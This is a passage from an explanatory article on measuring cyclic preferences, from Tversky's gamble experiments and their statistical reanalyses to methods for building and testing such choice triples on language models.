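Birnbaum's remedy is to look at whole patterns of answers. To use the *true-and-error model*, the experimenter asks about each pair twice in one short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, so a person who gives two different answers must have made an error in one of them. If the error rate for a pair is *e*, the answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). For example, if 18% of repeated pairs get different answers, *e* is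 0.1.

An experimenter who knows the error rate *e* can calculate how often a person truly prefers X from how often they choose it. If the person truly prefers X in a share *p* of sessions, they choose it with probability *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. For example, someone who chooses X 74% of the time with a 10% error rate truly prefers it in 80% of sessions.

The session has six questions for a triple, so there are 64 possible patterns of answers. The experimenter fits a model with an error rate for each pair and a probability for each of the eight possible sets of true preferences, two of which are cycles. The experimenter then refits the model with the probabilities of both cycles set to zero to test whether cycles are needed to explain the data.

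Repeating pairs within a session can separate choosers whose overall frequencies are identical. A threshold chooser with an error rate of one-third and a chooser who keeps one ranking for a whole session and makes no errors may both take every step of the cycle two-thirds of the time. Only the threshold chooser contradicts itself on repeated pairs, which it does 44% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether to attribute inconsistent answers mainly to errors or to changing preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues find it unsatisfying to blame errors when people choose each option about half the time, and prefer to treat the variation as real changes in what people want. Birnbaum replies that people do make mistakes, and that repeating questions can measure how often. The dispute affects how to interpret Tversky's results, because some of his participants' apparent cycles disappear under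 the mixture model.

### Weighing a limited number of answers

Because a person can answer each pair only a limited number of times, the observed frequencies can break a condition by chance. Suppose someone draws one of the advisor's three rankings at random for each choice and answers each pair 20 times. On average, two-thirds of the answers will agree with the cycle, but about a third of the time, at least 42 of the 60 (70%) will. The same person would reach 54 out of 60 less than once in 10,000 experiments.

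A *Bayes factor* measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Song and colleagues, in their 2025 study of Llama models, compared each transitivity condition with an unconstrained model, in which any pair can have any choice probability. They counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and values in between as inconclusive.

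If every combination of choice probabilities is equally likely at the start, the Bayes factor for a condition is the probability that it holds given the data, divided by its prior probability. For one triple, the prior probability is 3/4 for weak stochastic transitivity and 2/3 for the triangle inequality. If a chooser takes each step of a cycle 14 times out of 20, the probability that weak stochastic transitivity holds falls to about 11%. Its Bayes factor is then 0.15, which is substantial evidence against it. But the factor for the triangle inequality is about 0.57, which is too close to 1 to tell whether a mixture is responsible. With 18 out of 20 on every step, both factors are below 0.001.

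The starting chance also limits how strongly the data can support a condition. On one triple, the factor for weak stochastic transitivity cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, so even perfectly consistent choices cannot raise it to 3.16. Song and colleagues calculate that with five options, only 12% of the possible sets of probabilities satisfy the weak condition and 5% fit a mixture. The factors can therefore reach about 8 for the weak condition and 20 for the mixture.

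### Why the predicted direction makes a sharper test

By the same arithmetic, more specific predictions allow larger Bayes factors. The hypothesis that a triple has a majority cycle in either direction covers a quarter of the possible probabilities, so its Bayes factor against the unconstrained model can reach 4. Naming the direction halves that range and raises the limit to 8. Predicting that the chooser will take every step in that direction at least 75% of the time covers only 1/64 of the possible probabilities, which raises the limit to 64 but also makes the prediction much easier to refute.

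A test for any violation of transitivity must check many possible cycles, since five options can form 20 different three-option cycles. Finding a violation also does not identify the rule that produced it. Counting cycles can mislead about how far someone's choices are from a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person choosing among 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, who prefers the higher-numbered option in every pair but one. If the person prefers option 0 to option 2, there is one cycle. If the person instead prefers option 0 to option 101, there are 100 cycles, one for each option in between. In both cases, changing a single choice would give a perfect ranking. Triples that share a pair are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

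Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise studies that test only one cycle, often by comparing it with only one ranking. The cycle might fit the data better than that ranking, but another ranking or a mixture of rankings might fit better still. They object to testing each pair separately and recommend testing all the constraints together.

Fixing the prediction in advance answers part of this criticism, since the experimenter can't choose whichever cycle happens to appear. The predicted cycle must still fit the answers better than any of the six rankings or any mixture of them. An average clearly above two-thirds in the predicted direction shows this in a single comparison.

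### What changes with a language model

People remember their earlier answers, so experimenters take steps to keep choices independent. In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues mixed the gambles with distractors, separated repeats of a pair by at least five trials from the same set, and had each participant make 818 choices. A language model has no access to earlier exchanges unless the researcher includes them in the prompt. Song and colleagues ran each trial as a separate call, so one answer could not influence the next.

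However, the true-and-error model is unreliable for independent calls, because they have no session in which a preference stays fixed. Suppose an AI model draws one of the advisor's three rankings afresh for every call. It will contradict itself on 44% of repeated pairs. If the researcher treats those contradictions as errors, the equations give an error rate of one-third and a true preference for every step of the cycle. The researcher would conclude that the AI model's preferences are always cyclic, even though it had a consistent ranking on every call.

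Asking all the questions in one conversation would create something like a session, but the model's earlier answers could then influence its later ones. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, studied that influence by giving models a record of their ten most recent choices. They ran the questions in ten random orders because each order produces a different record.

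A researcher can read a model's choice probabilities directly by asking for a single label, such as "1" or "2", and looking up the probability of each. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. The two labels accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so rescaling discarded little. One call gives the exact choice probability for that prompt, and the researcher can check the triangle inequality by addition. If the true probability were 90%, an estimate from twenty sampled answers would be accurate only to within about 7 percentage points either way.

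Exact probabilities also help researchers detect indifference. People in a forced choice cannot say that they don't care, and Regenwetter and colleagues warn that choice rates near 50% easily produce false majority cycles. Buchanan and Foster point out that an indifferent model with no position bias should give each label half the probability. Researchers can see this even split directly.

The first label may differ from the answer the model would give after reasoning. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models they tested because they could not extract label probabilities after it, and they left out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide these probabilities. For a model that reasons before it answers, the researcher has to sample complete responses many times and use the statistics designed for people.

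Temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, can change the verdict too. Raising it pushes the probabilities of the two labels towards 50%. Suppose a model takes each step of a cycle with probability 0.8 at the standard temperature of 1, for a total of 2.4 around the cycle. At a temperature of 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, so each probability falls to two-thirds and the total falls to 2. The cycle now fits a mixture, but it still fails the weak condition because no probability has crossed 50%. Song and colleagues (2026) say this flattening is the likely reason more of their models' choices fitted a mixture at higher temperatures.

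### Presentation order, labels and pooling

A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect cycle if the researcher presents the pairs as X–Y, Y–Z and Z–X. It will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time, whatever the options are. Real models are less extreme, but many change their answers when the order changes.

*Counterbalancing* deals with this by presenting every pair in both orders. The model that always picks the first option then averages 50% on every pair. Labels need counterbalancing too, because a model might favour "1" over "2" wherever it appears. If the first option always carries the label "1", reversing the order balances both biases but can't separate them. Separating them requires four versions of each question, with each option in each position under each label. Chawla and colleagues used both orders, four wordings and randomly assigned labels.

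Averaging over the two orders also makes real preferences look weaker. If a model answers by position alone in half its calls and otherwise follows a 90% preference, it chooses the preferred option 70% of the time. A cycle with a 90% preference at every step would then only just exceed the two-thirds limit.

Averaging different prompts can do more damage. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which each set of answers fits a ranking, but their average does not:

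| | P(X over Y) | P(Y over Z) | P(X over Z) | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking X, Y, Z |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking Y, Z, X |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |

Pooling answers across wordings can also hide a cycle. If 90% of choices on each pair follow the predicted cycle under one wording, and 90% follow the opposite cycle under another, the average is 50% on every pair.

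The triangle inequality is safer when answers are pooled across prompts, because averaging can remove a violation but never create one. If every prompt gives probabilities that fit a mixture, so does their average, since a mixture of mixtures is a mixture. So if pooled answers exceed the two-thirds limit, at least one prompt must exceed it on its own. But pooled answers can violate the weak condition even if every prompt produced a consistent ranking.

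It makes sense to test each wording and presentation order separately before averaging. Wasson and colleagues tested 12 sets of answers per model this way, and Chawla and colleagues repeated their analysis with the wording and order held fixed. In a planned test, the predicted cycle should appear whether X is printed first or second, because the threshold rule gives the same answer in both cases.

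## What happened when people were given such choices?

Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. Each paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise. A gamble's expected value is its average payout over many spins.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
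| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prize on each card but showed the chance of winning only as the size of the black sector. He expected this to make prizes easier to compare than chances. He therefore expected some students to overlook a 1/24 difference in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when two gambles were far apart on the list.

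Eighteen Harvard undergraduates first chose from each of the four neighbouring pairs and from the pair A and E, three times each. Tversky invited back the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and usually took E over A. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would meet both conditions with probability 5/32, so about three of 18 such people would be expected to qualify.

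The eight students came back once a week for five weeks and answered each of the ten pairs 20 times in total. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The table shows how often one of them, Student 1, chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column:

| | B | C | D | E |
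|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| B | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C | | | 80% | 60% |
| D | | | | 85% |

Student 1 took A over C 70% of the time and C over E 60% of the time, but took E over A 85% of the time. Five of the ten triples form a majority cycle like this one, and they are the five that the threshold rule predicts for someone who ignores differences of two steps in probability but not three. The cycles are weak, though. On A, C and E, the student's choices followed the cycle 72% of the time on average, just above the two-thirds limit for a mixture of orderings.

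Six of the eight students had at least one majority cycle, all in the predicted direction. By Tversky's significance test, five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity. The same kind of test rejected the threshold rule for only one student, but it was lenient because it checked only the four neighbouring pairs and the pair A and E, and allowed any answers on the other five.

In an interview afterwards, one student described almost exactly the threshold rule, which is to take the higher prize when the gambles differ little and the better chance when they differ a lot. Tversky asked whether choosing this way might lead to intransitive preferences, and the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

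### Changing the steps between gambles

Tversky then tested three sets of gambles on 36 other students. Set I was the original, Set II had larger steps in the chance of winning, and Set III had smaller steps in the prize. Each student answered the five screening pairs from every set three times.

| Set | Step in chance | Step in prize | Students who met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/24 | 25 cents | 13 |
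| II | 2/24 | 25 cents | 6 |
| III | 1/24 | 10 cents | 8 |

If 36 people chose by coin flip, between five and six would meet the criterion on any one set, so the result for Set II is no better than chance. The threshold rule can explain the drop from Set I. A student who overlooks a difference of 1/24 but notices one of 2/24 will choose by the chance of winning on every pair in Set II, and so will have a consistent ranking.

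The threshold rule explains Set III less well, which has the same chances of winning as Set I. A student who ignores a difference of 1/24 should take the larger prize whether it is larger by 25 cents or by 10. An additive-difference rule predicts fewer cycles in Set III, because a smaller gain in the prize is less likely to outweigh the lower chance of winning. But the difference is only five students out of 36, which could be luck.

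### Choosing between college applicants

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two invented applicants to admit to a college. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. In each pair, the applicant who ranked higher on intellectual ability ranked lower on the other two traits.

In a preliminary session, the students compared all 45 possible pairs of ten applicants. Tversky kept the 15 students who mostly chose by stability and social facility when two applicants were close in ability, and by ability when they were far apart. He then built five new applicants for each student, with some ability gaps below that student's estimated threshold and others above it. About two weeks later, these students compared all ten pairs of their new applicants three times each.

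The students chose the less bright applicant 78% of the time on neighbouring pairs, but only 13% of the time on the three pairs with the largest gaps. Overall, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. Allowing for inconsistent answers, Tversky calculated that transitive preferences would have made 19.9% of triples intransitive, and the threshold rule 30.2%. One student chose the brighter applicant all 30 times and so never cycled.

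This is a close match, but the instructions may have helped produce it. Tversky told the students that ability would naturally matter most to them and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, the two beliefs that make the threshold rule sensible. The result is good evidence that people can choose this way, but weaker evidence that they would without encouragement. Tversky also mentions that far fewer students met his criterion in pilot studies that tested them in groups and described applicants on only two attributes.

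None of the 15 students realised that their preferences were intransitive. A few denied it and asked to see the record. One said there must have been a mistake, but called the threshold rule a reasonable way to choose once Tversky had explained it.

### How many of the eight students really cycled?

Researchers have argued for decades about the eight students in the gambling experiment. Iverson and Falmagne made the first serious challenge in 1985, when they showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution for his significance test. With the right one, they found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one student. Regenwetter and colleagues complain that few people noticed, having counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

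Regenwetter and colleagues then asked whether a mixture of orderings could explain the choices. Six students had choice frequencies outside the limits for a mixture, but only one was clearly too far outside for chance to explain, and another was borderline. Student 1's choices violated six of the triangle inequalities, but by such small amounts that a mixture would produce a result at least this extreme about a third of the time. Since Tversky had picked these eight students from 18 because they seemed likely to cycle, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the one clear violation could also be due to chance.

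Bayes factors give different results. According to Ranyard and colleagues, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six students and against a mixture for three, including Student 1. The two methods differ on Student 1 because a mixture could have produced the student's answers but explains them less well than the unconstrained model does.

| Analysis of the eight students | Violated weak stochastic transitivity | Did not fit a mixture |
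|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 | Not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | 1 | Not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | Not tested | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 (Bayes factors) | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 (significance test) | 3 | Not retested |

The result in the last row comes from a more accurate version of the corrected test, and Ranyard and colleagues say it replaces Iverson and Falmagne's result. About three of the eight students seem to have had cycles that are hard to explain away. If none of the ten volunteers whom Tversky sent home would have shown cycles, that is about three of all 18 volunteers.

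Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation, and added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as movie rentals and paperback books. Only one student's choices were significantly inconsistent with a mixture, on both sets of cash gambles. These were the only two significant results in 54 tests at the 5% level, where two or three would be expected by chance.

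They estimate that their test would catch 77% of choosers who do not fit a mixture. But they calculated this by drawing choice probabilities at random from all those a mixture rules out. Many of those imaginary choosers would be much further from a mixture than Student 1, whom the test did not catch, so a person with weak cycles could easily have passed.

### Hundreds of people and two ways of showing the odds

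In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave Tversky's gambles to much larger groups. In their first experiment, 417 students chose between the original gambles and another 327 chose between versions with prizes 100 times as large. Each student saw every pair twice, once in each order, with the chance of winning shown as a number.

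The majority took the better chance in all ten pairs, including the neighbouring ones. On gambles A, C and E, five of the 417 students gave the predicted cycle both times, and five gave the opposite cycle both times. With the larger prizes, one student gave the predicted cycle both times and one gave the opposite. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimate that 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had cyclic preferences on these three gambles. Tversky's results were persuasive because cycles in the predicted direction were more common, but there was no sign of that here.

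They suspected that printing the odds had made the difference, so they ran a second experiment with pie charts. Among the students, 27 of the 160 who saw only the charts met Tversky's screening criterion, compared with 10 of the 161 who also saw percentages. Another 340 people recruited online gave a similar result. Across both groups, about 6% of those who saw only the charts had cyclic preferences, nearly all in the predicted direction. Among those who also saw percentages, the estimates were 1.8% for the students and 1.1% for the online group.

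Birnbaum and Gutierrez think that a visual illusion causes these cycles. Two pie slices that differ by 1/24 look the same, so people treat the odds as equal and take the larger prize. If they are right, the choices of people who cycle may otherwise be transitive.

They also tested the threshold rule more directly. In one choice, a safe gamble had a 5% chance of paying $4.25 and otherwise paid $3.25, while a risky gamble had a 5% chance of paying $7.25 and otherwise paid $1.25. In another, the prizes were the same but both gambles had a 95% chance of paying the larger amount. Someone who compares gambles attribute by attribute finds no difference in probability in either case, so they should make the same choice both times. But an estimated 95% of people preferred the safe gamble in the first choice and only 7% in the second. Of the 37 students who had met Tversky's criterion, 26 switched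 this way every time they saw the two choices.

This is a problem for both the additive-difference rule and the threshold rule, because under either rule an attribute adds nothing when two options are equal on it. Most of these students seem to have weighted each prize by its probability, at least when the probabilities were extreme.

Later experiments with 136 students used three sets of gambles with the same steps in probability and prizes, so a threshold rule that explained a student's choices in two sets also made predictions about the third. The students saw numerical odds and answered each pair many times. In 333 cases, a student's most common pattern of answers was the same in both presentation orders, and 7 of those patterns were cyclic. Only one student cycled in two sets in a way that a single threshold rule could explain. That student also switched between safe and risky gambles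 in 43 of 44 tests like the one above, which no threshold rule allows.

### Which rule predicts the cycles?

Evidence for real cycles has become stronger since then, but evidence for the threshold rule has not. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, which involved 116 people in all. They fitted their additive-difference and threshold models to each person's choices and compared them with transitive models. For 35% of the 116 people, they found strong Bayesian support for a model that predicts majority cycles. In calculating this share, they counted 26 people as non-cyclers because the original researchers had screened them out and their data were unavailable.

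A flexible model can fit noise, so a good fit matters less than whether researchers can predict who will cycle. Tversky's study and one of the later studies used a pretest to do this. For two other studies, Ranyard and colleagues made predictions from the same people's answers in another condition, such as choosing under time pressure. A model with cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to cycle, but for only 4 of the other 31. Stable cyclic preferences would produce this result, whereas chance errors in the first set of answers would not carry over to the second in this way.

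The prediction worked less well in the repetition by Regenwetter and colleagues, holding for two of six people. Ranyard and colleagues still found, when they compared all the models directly on that experiment, that a model with majority cycles had the most support for four of the 18 students. A mixture could account for nearly all of those choices too, so the two teams' disagreement about this experiment is mainly over whether a majority cycle that fits a mixture should count as a violation.

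The additive-difference model did much better than the threshold model. Among the 41 people for whom a model with cycles had strong support, the evidence favoured the additive-difference version for 31 and the threshold version for four, and could not separate them for the other six. The averages for Student 1 show why. The table gives how often this student took the larger prize, by the number of steps between the gambles:

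| Steps apart | Larger prize chosen | Fitted additive-difference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

Student 1's choices shifted gradually, without the sudden drop that a threshold would cause. The student probably noticed the small differences in probability and gave them some weight, but gave disproportionately more weight to the large ones.

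Tversky used the threshold rule to find options that would produce cycles. This worked even though the rule seems to be wrong for most of the people who cycled, because the additive-difference rule can predict cycles on the same triples. The results with safe and risky gambles are a reason to be cautious about the additive-difference rule too, since it may describe how people trade off prizes and chances within a narrow range but not how they choose between gambles in general.

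### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use the speed of people's answers to distinguish cycles that reflect preferences from cycles caused by errors. People take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes on them, so a cycle caused by errors should include at least some slow choices.

Response times can be used to test whether someone prefers X to Y. The test requires that X was chosen more often than Y among all the answers given within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit. If people answer faster when their preference is stronger, passing this test proves that the person's underlying preference favours X, however the errors are distributed. If all the choices in a cycle pass, then under the same assumption no model that adds errors to transitive preferences can explain them.

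This method was applied to two existing experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. The method is demanding, and could establish every preference in only 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. The median person's preferences were intransitive in about 20% of these cases in the first experiment and 9% in the second.

One participant in the smaller experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same person completed a cycle by choosing the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the response-time test, although the last looks weak from the percentages alone. Another participant had a similar cycle, with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but one preference failed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues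 treat that cycle as inconclusive.

The first participant's cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one Tversky predicted. This person chose the gamble with the better chance of winning when the two gambles were close, and the one with the larger prize when they were far apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the most common cycles as chains of small trade-offs that people accept one at a time but reject when they add up. Their example runs in the same direction as this participant's cycle. Their results are therefore good evidence that some people have cyclic preferences, but they do not show that those people ignore small differences in probability.

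### How many people should one expect to cycle?

Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences range from about 1% to more than a third, partly because researchers have counted different things. Birnbaum and Gutierrez's lowest figures cover a single triple, A, C and E. Someone who ignores a one-step difference in probability but not a two-step difference would choose consistently on that triple but cycle on A, B and C. Ranyard and colleagues count anyone whose best-supported model implies a majority cycle, even a weak one, on any of the ten triples.

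Differences in counting cannot explain the whole gap, because by the same screening criterion, 36% of Tversky's students qualified on Set I, against fewer than 10% of the students who saw the odds only as numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez could not fully reproduce his rate even with pie charts. They suggest that the slices were harder to compare on his loose cards than on charts lined up on a screen. But they also mention an earlier study by Budescu and Weiss, where four of eleven people met the criterion with text on a computer, so the display may not be the only cause.

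A new test on people would probably find cycles in a minority of them, and might find almost none if the steps are the wrong size or if the numbers make small differences obvious. Numbers could have this effect in tests of language models too, because a written question usually gives every price and probability in digits, the format in which Birnbaum and Gutierrez found the fewest cycles.

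## How are triples built for a particular model?

In his first experiment, Tversky gave every student the same gambles, which could reveal only thresholds that suited the gambles' spacing. He recognized this drawback, noting that the difference between IQs of 123 and 127 may seem significant to one person and negligible to another. One remedy he suggests is to treat each person as a separate experiment and build the options to fit that person, as he did with the college applicants.

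Triples are easier to build for a language model than for a person, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The researcher finds two attributes that affect the model's choices and works out which is the main one. The researcher then estimates the threshold from one set of choices and builds new options around it. Before testing any triples, the researcher writes down which ones should cycle.

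### Choosing two attributes that the model uses

Asking a model what it cares about is a poor way to choose the attributes. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models from four families choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A drug, for example, was rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

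Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices. It multiplies the difference on each attribute by a weight and adds the results to give the odds of choosing one option. The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new pairs, but the attribute that the model named as most important had the largest influence in the formula only 61% of the time.

They also replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border. The irrelevant attribute had the largest influence in fewer than 2% of choices. In another check, they set one attribute to "medium" for both drugs, or deleted it, to see whether the choice changed. Either check would help a researcher confirm that a model uses an attribute before building triples on it. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) measures attribute weights on a larger scale, using 10,000 randomly generated immigration cases.

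However, a formula like this can miss a threshold below which the model ignores differences. It assumes that the difference between low and high counts exactly twice as much as the difference between low and medium, so it trades attributes off at a fixed rate and rules out cycles from the start. Giving one-level and two-level differences separate weights solves this. If the model ignores small differences, the one-level weight will be close to zero.

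The main attribute decides the model's choice when options are far apart. To find it, the researcher can order options so that one attribute improves as the other gets worse, then compare the model's choices between close options with its choices between distant ones. If a model chooses by savings when two delivery plans are similar and by reliability when they are very different, reliability is its main attribute. If it chooses by the same attribute at every distance, the steps between neighboring options are the wrong size or the model has no threshold. Telling a model which attribute matters most, as Tversky told his students, would only test whether it follows instructions.

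### Estimating the threshold

In the preliminary session of his college-applicant experiment, Tversky estimated each student's threshold. He invented ten applicants whose ability rose from 63 to 90 in steps of 3 points, while their emotional stability fell from 96 to 42 and their social facility from 95 to 5. Each student compared all 45 pairs once.

For each possible difference in ability, Tversky counted two kinds of choice:

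- *n* is the number of times the student chose the less able applicant, among pairs with that difference or a smaller one.
- *m* is the number of times the student chose the more able applicant, among pairs with that difference or a larger one.

The threshold rule predicts the first kind of choice at small differences and the second at large ones, so the best estimate is the difference with the largest *n* + *m*. These are the results for one student:

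| Difference in ability | Pairs with this difference | Less able applicant chosen | *n* | *m* | *n* + *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 18 | **35** |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| 15 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 24 |

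The sum is largest at a difference of 9 points, where 17 + 18 = 35, so Tversky estimated this student's threshold as 9. The fit is a little worse than 35 out of 45, because the seven pairs that differ by exactly 9 points count towards the total whichever applicant the student chose. The rule correctly predicts 28 of the other 38 choices. The student also chose the more able applicant gradually more often as the difference grew, without a sudden change at 9 points.

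Tversky sorted the students into four groups by threshold and wrote a new set of applicants for each group. Ability rose by 3, 6, 9 or 12 points per step, depending on the set. He wanted a two-step difference to equal the threshold, but the match was sometimes rough, since no set had a two-step difference of exactly 9.

The test that followed supported the estimates. In Tversky's results, the students chose the less able applicant 67 times out of 135 on the two-step pairs, almost exactly the half expected at a threshold.

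With a model, the researcher can measure the choice probability for every pair and find the difference at which it crosses 50%. This *switch point* is useful even if the model gives small differences some weight, because a threshold rule and an additive-difference rule with the same switch point can predict the same cycles. The researcher should estimate the switch point separately at the low and high ends of the scale, since Tversky warns that a threshold may vary along it.

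The safest step between neighbouring plans in a triple is two-thirds of the switch point, because this keeps every gap well away from the switch point. For example, if a model switches at a gap of 6 points of reliability, steps of 4 points put neighbouring plans 4 points apart and the outer plans 8 points apart, so each gap is 2 points from the switch point.

### Where the cycles should appear

Suppose there are five options, *a* to *e*. Each step from one letter to the next improves the main attribute by the same amount and worsens the second. A chooser who ignores differences of up to *k* steps in the main attribute picks the earlier option when two options are at most *k* steps apart, and the later one otherwise.

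As with the delivery plans, three options in alphabetical order form a cycle if the two inner gaps are each at most *k* steps and the outer gap, their sum, is more than *k*. For example, *a*, *b* and *d* have inner gaps of one and two steps and an outer gap of three, so they form a cycle only if *k* is 2. The same reasoning covers all ten triples:

| Triples | Inner gaps | Outer gap | Steps ignored when they form a cycle |
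|---|---|---|---|
| *abc*, *bcd*, *cde* | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *abd*, *acd*, *bce*, *bde* | 1 and 2, in either order | 3 | 2 |
| *ace* | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| *abe*, *ade* | 1 and 3, in either order | 4 | 3 |

A chooser who ignores none of the four steps, or all of them, makes every choice by a single attribute and so forms no cycles. Every predicted cycle runs in the same direction. On *abd*, for example, the chooser takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *d*, and *d* over *a*.

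Two of Tversky's students fit different rows of this table on the same gambles. Student 1's five majority cycles match those listed for two ignored steps. Student 6 chose the larger prize more often than not in every pair except A and E, which are four steps apart, and so had majority cycles only on *abe*, *ace* and *ade*. Student 6's choices fit closely, although the choice between B and E was nearly even, with B chosen 55% of the time.

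The table lets a researcher test whether cycles appear exactly where the rule predicts. Choices on ten pairs can turn out in 1,024 ways, of which 120 are rankings. A researcher who has estimated that a model ignores two steps predicts only one of the 1,024. If the model cycles on *abc* instead, the estimate was wrong, even though the cycle runs in the right direction.

Using all ten pairs matters because a few pairs can suggest a cycle where there is none. For example, a person who consistently ranks the gambles E, A, B, C, D has no cycle but still passes Tversky's screening criterion, because they choose the larger prize in three of the four neighbouring pairs and choose E over A.

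When the model ignores two steps, the researcher needs control triples from outside the set of five options. Five options can form at most five cyclic triples, so if all five predicted triples cycle, the other five cannot, and their lack of cycles is not separate evidence for the rule. In that case, each option also wins exactly two of its four comparisons, so a researcher who only counted wins would see a five-way tie and might conclude that the model was indifferent.

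### New options and a written prediction

The test should use different options from the ones used to estimate the threshold. If the researcher reads exact choice probabilities from a model, repeating a question will give essentially the same answer, so it doesn't test the prediction. New options might start from a different level of reliability or describe a different kind of service, provided the researcher has checked that the same threshold applies to them.

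The written prediction should include the main attribute, the switch point, the triples that should cycle and the direction of each cycle. Wasson and colleagues point out that it also needs a standard for how often a model must choose one option over another before that counts as a preference. The two-thirds limit for a mixture of orderings is one candidate.

The researcher should also record the exact version of the model, since a threshold estimated on one version may be wrong for the next. Song and colleagues published an identifier for each version of Llama they tested because developers keep modifying their models.

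### Models that can calculate

Tversky showed students the chance of winning on a spinner, so they could not calculate a gamble's exact expected value. A model that is told the chance is 7/24 and the prize is $5.00 can simply multiply them. Expected value rises steadily from gamble A to gamble E, so a model that chooses by expected value will always take the gamble with the better chance and never cycle. Its choices will look the same as those of a threshold rule that ignores no steps, but they may show only that the model can do arithmetic.

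Many recent models do seem to choose this way. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They used three basic pairs:

| Pair | First gamble | Second gamble | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
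| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Ge and colleagues presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders. They asked for the answer alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation. They also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This came to 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximises expected payoff. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. The human participants' choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's. No leading model chose much like the human participants, and the closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose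 choices had a correlation of 0.42 with theirs.

Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains why some behave like reasoning models and others like conversational models. For example, the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaves like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaves like a reasoning model.

These models are all at least a year old. The study does not test for cycles, because its three pairs of gambles cannot form a triple. Its first pair also cannot distinguish between the two rules, because a model that ignores a 1-point difference in probability will take the $100 gamble, and so will one that calculates expected value. The results still suggest that a reasoning model will probably not cycle on simple money gambles, though it may behave differently with other attributes.

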